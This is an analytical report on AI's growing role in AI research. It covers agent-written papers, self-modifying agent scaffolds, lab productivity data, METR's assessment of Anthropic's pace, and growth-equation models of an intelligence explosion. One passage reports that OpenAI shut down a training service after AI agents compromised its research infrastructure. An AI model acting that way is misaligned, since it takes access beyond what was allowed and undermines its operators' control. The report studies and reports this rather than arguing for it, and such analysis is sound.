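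The papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised Kirgis's collaborators, as nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and close to those of the human researchers. But the agents dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments and then wrote papers about the failures. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

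The agents also handled criticism badly. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the project. A skilled researcher would probably have concluded that the approach wasn't working. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and found nearly all the same failings.

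Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and models have improved since. Still, one grader was certain of his verdict and the other was confident, and how the agents failed is at least as informative as the scores.

Anthropic's study of automated safety research had a very different result. The question was whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of them wrong, and the aim is for it to do better than its teacher. The floor is the weak model's own accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap it closes:

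share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, for instance, a method that reaches 70% closes half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings, closed 97%.

The agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, probably ten times as many working hours as the two researchers had. The problem also suited them. Anthropic had chosen small models, with about half a billion and four billion weights, partly so that each training run would take less than two hours and the agents could learn quickly whether an idea had worked. Their winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Anthropic calls the project open-ended because the agents designed every experiment. Kirgis and colleagues class it with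 the tasks a computer can check, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Both descriptions are accurate, and the project is stronger evidence that AI can search for a solution than that it can find a good question.

### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic's next-step test comes closest to measuring research taste directly. Models proposed a next step at moments when researchers had taken a wrong turn, seeing only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's idea was better than the researchers' own choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, won 64% five months later. With only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

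Anthropic picked moments when people had erred, so the 64% success rate is not evidence that the model has better judgement overall. Where researchers had chosen well, the models' success rate was about 20%. As a rough estimate, if both rates held for all decisions, a model would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of the researchers' choices were mistakes (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% = 50%). The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress, because the models faced the same moments.

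METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year ago it rated models "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can be competent without being one that METR would choose to run.

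### Why cheap checking matters

AI does best on research tasks whose results can be checked quickly and with few resources, partly because training rewards whatever a computer can score. Judging a research direction takes a long time, and experts may still disagree about it.

A quick, easy check also helps after training, because an agent can make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try. If the tries are independent, at least one of 100 will succeed more than 99% of the time, and the agent can use a reliable check to find it. Without a check, the agent has to submit one of the 100 more or less at random, so its chance is still 5%. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, but making many attempts and checking them is how agents can do so well at speedruns without unusual insight.

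An AI that could judge research reliably would extend both advantages to original work. The study by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't show that AI reviewers can do so. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers deserved to be rejected, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Researchers have tested AI far more often on tasks that a computer can score, because benchmarks for those tasks are easier to build. These are also the tasks where AI is strongest, so high scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how well it does research that they don't cover.

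### Agents that improve themselves

Some agents can already rewrite part of themselves, called the scaffold. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is an ordinary program that gives the model instructions and tools and controls when it runs. Unlike the model's weights, the scaffold is text that the agent can read and edit.

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and builds up an archive of variants. In each round, an agent from the archive changes its own code, and the system tests the new version on a set of programming tasks. In the published experiment, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

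Zhang and colleagues also tested for recursion by rerunning the search with the original agent making all the changes, instead of the improved ones. Progress was slower and levelled off sooner. This is some of the clearest evidence that an improved agent can be better at making the next improvement. This is possible here because rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving agents. But the underlying model and parts of the search procedure stayed fixed, which limits how far the agent can improve.

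AIDE², from the company Weco, works on research instead of general programming, and Kirgis and colleagues list it among the cases where agents have outdone human experts. Its inner loop runs machine-learning experiments. Its outer loop changes the inner loop's tools and instructions, tests each change on separate benchmarks, and keeps those that score better. A higher score means the inner loop has become better at running experiments. To demonstrate recursion, the improved inner loop would have to take over the outer loop's job and do that better too.

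Companies have begun to use AI to improve the models they sell. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its "draft model", a small model that guesses the next few words so that the main model can check them all at once. GPT-5.6 Sol also monitored the training and stepped in when hardware failed. This work made producing text more than 15% more efficient, which made GPT-5.6 Sol cheaper to run but not more intelligent. The gain still helps research, because the same chips can now do more AI work, including work on the next draft model. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, OpenAI doesn't mention this contribution in the 81-page system card, so it is hard to tell how much of the work the AI did.

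All of these tests cover one component or one round of improvement. The post about Claude Fable's speedrun describes a hypothetical, fuller test: replace all of Anthropic's researchers with copies of Claude Opus 4.8, give them the company's computing power and data, and see whether they can produce Mythos. Only a frontier company has the resources to try this. Google DeepMind has set two thresholds, one for automating machine-learning research and one for accelerating it. Its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

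## Has AI progress sped up as a result?

AI progress has probably sped up at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Google DeepMind's own figures from October 2026 show no significant speed-up. OpenAI's models became much better at predicting text during 2026, though AI assistance is only one possible cause. All three companies use AI heavily in their research, so the amount of work AI does is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving.

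### More code, more agents, more experiments

Until early 2025, AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of it, according to Anthropic. The amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level.

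OpenAI has also measured how long the agents in its research organisation work. Before June 2026, they worked fewer hours in total than the people there did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

These figures measure how much AI the companies use, not how much they get from it. An hour an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as an hour in which it finds a good one. The number of experiments per researcher is a closer measure of research output, and at OpenAI it reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI points out that its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025, so researchers might have run more experiments anyway.

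### Why code counts and surveys exaggerate

Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

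Coding is also only part of research. METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. If each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone more than double that output in all of the economic models in Kwa (2026). Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and the one about conciseness is easy to doubt, since an agent can write a hundred lines where a person would have written forty.

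Surveys avoid the problem of counting lines but depend on people's judgement. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks for details that would make the answer easier to interpret, such as the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

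In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. A survey about Mythos Preview's abilities was also small. Four of its 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. METR's own survey gave an average uplift of around 2, but METR (2026) urges as much caution about that figure as about Anthropic's.

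METR has good reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents, which are far better, but the developers' misjudgement is more relevant. They thought that AI had cut a 100-minute task to 80 minutes, when it had lengthened it to 119, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold, though nobody knows whether the same correction applies.

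When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, many developers left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped less with the remaining tasks, so the result likely understated the speed-up.

### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine confidential data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interview staff. METR concluded that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI's help with research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

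The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. The newer unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue this from the public models alone.

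Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also stresses that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the faster pace than for the explanation of it.

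Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

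### How much uplift would double the pace?

Cotra also calculates that AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as productive to double the overall rate of progress, because better software is only one source of progress and researchers' work is only one input to better software.

Suppose a model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and s the growth rate of efficiency before AI helped, so that overall progress is s + c. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency has to grow at a new rate, s′, to double the total:

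s′ + c = 2(s + c), and therefore s′/s = 2 + c/s

If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, efficiency now has to grow three times as fast as before. If efficiency used to contribute twice as much as compute, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so with fixed experiment compute, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Later improvements are also harder to find, so she raises the final figure to perhaps ten. That would be equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work in one day.

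Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match for her calculation. The match is weaker support than it seems, because she assumes, rather than shows, that AI caused the doubling, and the staff estimates may be too high.

The same reasoning also works in reverse. If the fourfold uplift from March's survey was correct, software progress would have doubled in speed, because the square root of 4 is 2. If software and compute used to contribute equally, overall progress would then have been only 1.5 times as fast, so researchers can notice a large change in their own work while the models they build improve only moderately faster.

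### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had been rising at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

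Six weeks later, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. He told the Financial Times that RSI was a major factor in both the quality of recent models and the speed of their release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu used the term RSI loosely, to mean AI that helps researchers, and didn't claim that the loop ran on its own.

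Both statements could be true, because they make different comparisons. The October report compares the present pace with the past pace. Kavukcuoglu was explaining recent gains, which implies a comparison with what the laboratory would have achieved this year without AI. If improvements are getting harder to find, progress without AI could be well below last year's. For example, if Google DeepMind would have made only 60% as much progress as last year without AI, and AI supplied the other 40%, the index would rise at its old rate and AI would still be a major factor.

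The accounts of Argon are harder to reconcile. The October report attributes Argon's unusually good score to computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu attributes the run of releases that began with Argon to help from AI. The report's "organisational investment" might include better AI tools, or opinions inside the company might have changed. The October report is better evidence about the speed of progress because it rests on measurements over time, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure to check. The pace of releases adds little evidence, since each of the four models offers a different trade-off between speed and depth, and a company can turn one underlying advance into several products.

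### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a more direct record of one kind of progress, in how well its models predict text before any post-training. Jakub Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this predictive ability is key to understanding how AI advances, because most other methods make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

The measure is called loss. A model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first piece that actually appeared, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on for N pieces, then

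loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Lower values are better. Perplexity is the same quantity without the logarithm. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data and only the few most recent models, so a new model could change it considerably.

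Steady growth in computing power would not normally produce this pattern. According to scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. So if compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should fall by less each year. Something else must have changed, such as the training method, the data or how fast OpenAI increased the compute for pretraining.

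In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that the change came from a backlog. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. In about March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then scale up in several quick steps. If gw is right, ordinary human research would explain the sudden improvement, and the sevenfold ratio would partly reflect unusually slow progress over the previous two years.

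gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, not as an established fact. It has the advantage of making a prediction. A backlog runs out, so loss should soon return to a slower decline. If AI's contribution to research is growing, the fast decline should continue for longer. The record is still too short to tell.

Broader measures of ability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, don't show a matching break. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer. Loss doesn't measure how well they do this, so a model could be much better at prediction and only somewhat better on tests. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a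 note that received less review than its usual reports.

Loss also leaves out a growing part of AI development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published the company's loss curve. Such curves could show that pretraining progress has sped up, but the speedup could come from AI systems doing research, human researchers or a larger budget.

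### What else changed at the same time

AI companies have increased their computing power, spending and staff while their researchers have started using AI agents. Suppose a laboratory's models start to improve twice as fast in a year when it adopts agents, doubles its chips, hires a third more people and switches to a new training method. Comparing that year with the one before wouldn't show how much each change contributed.

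New methods alone can speed up AI progress considerably. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of ability, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Companies were then doing more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power on each answer. AI was still doing little research on its own, so it probably didn't cause much of the acceleration. The fourth measure, from a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because the new training hadn't focused on such conditions.

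When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it interviewed the people behind the model's main advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson also thinks that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. METR's conclusion, as Cotra summarises it, is that the acceleration may have begun for a mixture of reasons, but AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued.

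Even the effects of AI and computing power are hard to separate, because AI agents need chips too. A company that gives its agents more chips may have fewer left for experiments, or may buy enough for both. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. With those figures, an analyst could at least check whether progress had sped up by more than the extra computing power and staff would explain.

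### What a clean test would compare

A company could settle much of this by randomly dividing its research teams into two groups, one using the newest AI agents and the other using none. Both groups would have equally skilled people and the same starting model, computing budget and deadline. The chips that run the agents would count towards the budget, so that extra hardware couldn't explain any gain. At the end, each group would train a model with the same amount of compute, and the company would compare how good the two models were.

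A third group could use agents from a year earlier. If the newest agents helped much more than the old ones, AI's contribution would be growing, and that growth matters more for a feedback loop than whether AI helps at all.

The experiment would have to last for months, since some improvements show up only in large training runs, and the groups couldn't share discoveries during that time. Few companies in a close race would take AI away from a third of their researchers, and some of those researchers might refuse to work without it, as developers in METR's study did.

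Interruptions to normal work could offer an easier test. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted the use of its Astra model. Over the following week, the research workloads OpenAI analysed used 59% less computing power on Astra-type models, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving to other models. OpenAI did not report the effect on the pace of research. The restrictions also affected the training runs themselves, so a slowdown wouldn't have shown how much the agents' help was worth. Measuring that would require an interruption that removed the agents but left the experiments running.

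## When does the feedback loop accelerate instead of fading?

AI could double the speed of research without starting an intelligence explosion. Research might continue at the doubled pace, or slow again as good ideas become scarce. Progress keeps accelerating only if the extra research done by better AI outweighs the added difficulty of each new improvement. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, treats these as opposing forces, and a short equation from economics shows which is stronger.

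### Better machines without an explosion

I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into steps to identify its assumptions. In his version, people build a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves. That machine is also a better designer, so it can build another that improves on it by at least as much. Repeating this enough times leads to superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

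The argument depends on the words "at least as much", which in turn depend on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also describes how this might fail. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, the third gains 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, just as Good said, but the gains compound to only about 21%.

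Intelligence has no agreed unit, so "proportionate" is hard to define. Chalmers points out that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He suggests replacing intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Economists use software quality, counting software as twice as good if it gets the same result from half the computing.

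### The growth equation

Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a description of technology in general, and Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of a laboratory's software, E its research effort, and dA/dt the speed at which A rises. Suppose at first that every researcher adds the same percentage to software quality each year, however good the software already is and however many colleagues they have. With suitable units,

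dA/dt = A · E

and a staff of constant size produces steady exponential growth. Real research is less obliging, for two reasons.

Researchers who work at the same time sometimes try the same idea or have to wait for each other's results. Replacing E with E^λ accounts for this. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6.

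Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and dividing by A^β allows for that. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage gain that the same staff can achieve in a year. If β is 0.43, each doubling cuts it by about a quarter. With both changes, the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves per unit of time:

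growth rate = E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, research effort E rises only when the laboratory hires. Without hiring, each improvement in software quality A raises A^β and lowers the growth rate. To keep the rate constant, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort sustains λ/β doublings of software quality. This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort. If r is 2, a laboratory that doubles its staff every two years can double its software quality every year.

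Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the AI workforce, so E = kA, where k depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β now decides what happens:

- If λ is greater than β, r is above 1. The growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates.
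- If λ equals β, r is exactly 1. The growth rate stays the same and progress is exponential.
- If λ is less than β, r is below 1. The growth rate falls as software improves, so the push from automation fades.

In an old version of the argument, research never gets harder. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are themselves computer programs, the first doubling still takes two years, but the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. In the equation, this corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0.

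More chips raise k, which speeds up progress immediately, but they don't change the exponent. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a day. If expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's models, the starting workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Even a fading loop could therefore begin with a burst of very fast progress.

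*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and a loop that has just begun to amplify itself may at first look like an ordinary speed-up. So even if Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, that doesn't establish whether the company has crossed the threshold.

Burtsev also finds that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose feedback exactly offsets rising difficulty at a value of 1. Two similar laboratories each get 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, which reach them through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Neither would keep accelerating alone, but the total of 1.1 puts both above the threshold.

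### The same r at different speeds

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three branches of AI research. These values give an r of about 1.39. They assume the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the recent pace. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next takes 76% as long. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

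The value of r alone doesn't determine how fast the loop goes. If λ = 0.60 and β = 0.43, their ratio is about 1.40, almost the same as before, but their difference is only 0.17. Each doubling then takes 89% as long as the last, and the pace becomes ten times as fast only after about 36 months.

The table compares these two cases with a steady one and a fading one. The first row uses Chan and colleagues' values, and the others are illustrations, not estimates. In every row, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

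| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings | Pace after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 18 months | 15 times the starting pace |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.40 | 89% | 28 months | 3.2 times |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 100% | 45 months | Unchanged |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 132% | 17.6 years | One sixteenth |

In the fading case, progress slows but never stops, so software still goes through the ten doublings that make it about a thousand times better. The first four doublings take 4.5, 5.9, 7.8 and 10.3 months, and by the end of the fifth, progress is a quarter as fast as it was at the start.

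The distinction between ratio and difference matters because we can estimate only the ratio from steady past growth. If research effort doubled every two years while software doubled every year, r was 2, but λ and β could have been 1 and 0.5, or 0.4 and 0.2. To estimate λ separately, we need data from periods when effort grew unusually fast or slowly.

A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if newcomers made everyone else more productive. Ord makes the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because extra researchers duplicate work and take time to coordinate. With r at 1.39 and λ no higher than 1, the tenfold pace would take at least 23 months instead of 17. Chan and colleagues' example is therefore stronger evidence that a loop with these returns accelerates than that it reaches the tenfold pace within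 a year and a half.

The loop's speed also depends on how long each cycle takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same multiplication factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

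Readers who compare papers should check what r stands for. Ord uses the letter for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in dA/dt once AI does all the research. To convert from r = λ/β,

Ord's r = 1 + β(r − 1)

In both versions, the feedback loop switches from fading to accelerating at r = 1, but the values of r can differ elsewhere. For the table's second row, Ord's r is 1.17 instead of 1.40. For the first row, both are about 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1.

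### Do ideas get harder too quickly?

Long before anyone tried to measure r for AI research, Yudkowsky framed the question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much new thinking power an AI gains by using what it already has to improve itself. He sketched three outcomes. In a "fizzle", the returns are too small to sustain the process. In a "combustion", they are slightly more than enough, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", they are far more than enough, and one system improves so quickly that no one else can keep up.

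The argument that the feedback loop will fade starts from the fact that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. Suppose an AI gets back only the natural logarithm of the work it invests. A million units of work then return 13.8 units. If the AI adds those 13.8 units to the original million and invests again, the return is the same to three decimal places, so reinvesting achieves practically nothing.

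Yudkowsky thinks an explosion is more likely, partly because of human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't require exponentially more natural selection. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evolutionary record is evidence that minds at about the human level had room to improve, but natural selection is so unlike AI research that we can infer little from it about how hard the next training method will be to find.

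Yudkowsky's evidence from chess is mixed. Giving the same program exponentially more computing produces only linear gains in its rating, which fits the argument that the feedback loop would fizzle. But the later program Deep Rybka 3 scored about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, while using about a fifth of the computing. Without better ideas, that gain would have taken vastly more hardware. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers all these examples and that researchers need models of what causes progress in each case.

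In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with those who expect an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the slow, foolish fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. An AI researcher would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of improvement becomes large after many rounds.

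A positive β isn't enough to make the loop fade, though Thorstad is right that AI can't make β disappear. In Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling of software quality halves what the same effort can achieve, but progress still accelerates because effort grows enough to more than compensate.

Thorstad's own example of chips shows how this can happen. If research became 18 times less productive while chips kept improving at the same rate, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore sustained about five doublings of transistors, so r was roughly 5. Yudkowsky also used the chip industry to argue for high returns, on the grounds that Intel's research spending grew exponentially but its chips improved even faster.

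The figure of 5 doesn't apply to AI software, because it includes money and equipment as well as researchers. A software loop on fixed chips adds only AI labour, which makes r lower. But the figure shows that r can be well above 1 even when research productivity is falling steeply. Chips were designed by people, whose numbers didn't double whenever transistor counts did, so chips didn't improve explosively.

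Thorstad also objects to the assumption that E is proportional to A. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing has brought roughly linear gains. Better software might likewise add less and less to research.

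The equation can include this by making E proportional to A^θ instead of A. The growth rate then varies as A^(λθ−β), and progress accelerates only if λθ is greater than β. With Chan and colleagues' values, θ has to be above 0.72, so doubling software quality must raise research effort by at least 65%. The same calculation applies while people still do part of the research, because better software then increases only the AI's part of the effort.

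Whether Thorstad's objection succeeds depends on how the software improves. If the software needs half as much computing to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and θ is 1 whether or not any copy is more intelligent. If the improvement produces a more capable model, nobody knows how many extra researchers it is worth. Chan and colleagues call their assumption of proportionality "potentially questionable". They also note that it could underestimate the effect, because many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

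Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he thinks a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain well over 10%. As evidence, he suggests that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person enabled Alan Turing to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

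Thorstad has two good replies. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so his success is weak evidence about later rounds. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence isn't the same as the ability to design intelligent machines. The growth equation avoids the second problem by leaving intelligence out, but it still faces the first, because λ and β could also change as research moves on.

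### How long could the acceleration last?

If the doubling times in Chan and colleagues' example kept shrinking, they would add up to about 19 months, by which time software quality would be infinite. That can't happen because computing has physical limits, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that acceleration at one moment doesn't imply that it will continue forever.

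The prediction that progress reaches infinity comes from the form of the equation, not from acceleration itself. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A log A, each doubling of A adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it, so progress keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date. Over a limited range the two equations could be hard to tell apart, and a forecast for the first few doublings doesn't depend on which one is right.

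In Burtsev's model, progress accelerates while the current approach to AI has room for improvement. Research gets harder as the approach nears its limit, and eventually this difficulty outweighs the effect of the feedback. A new kind of architecture could then raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

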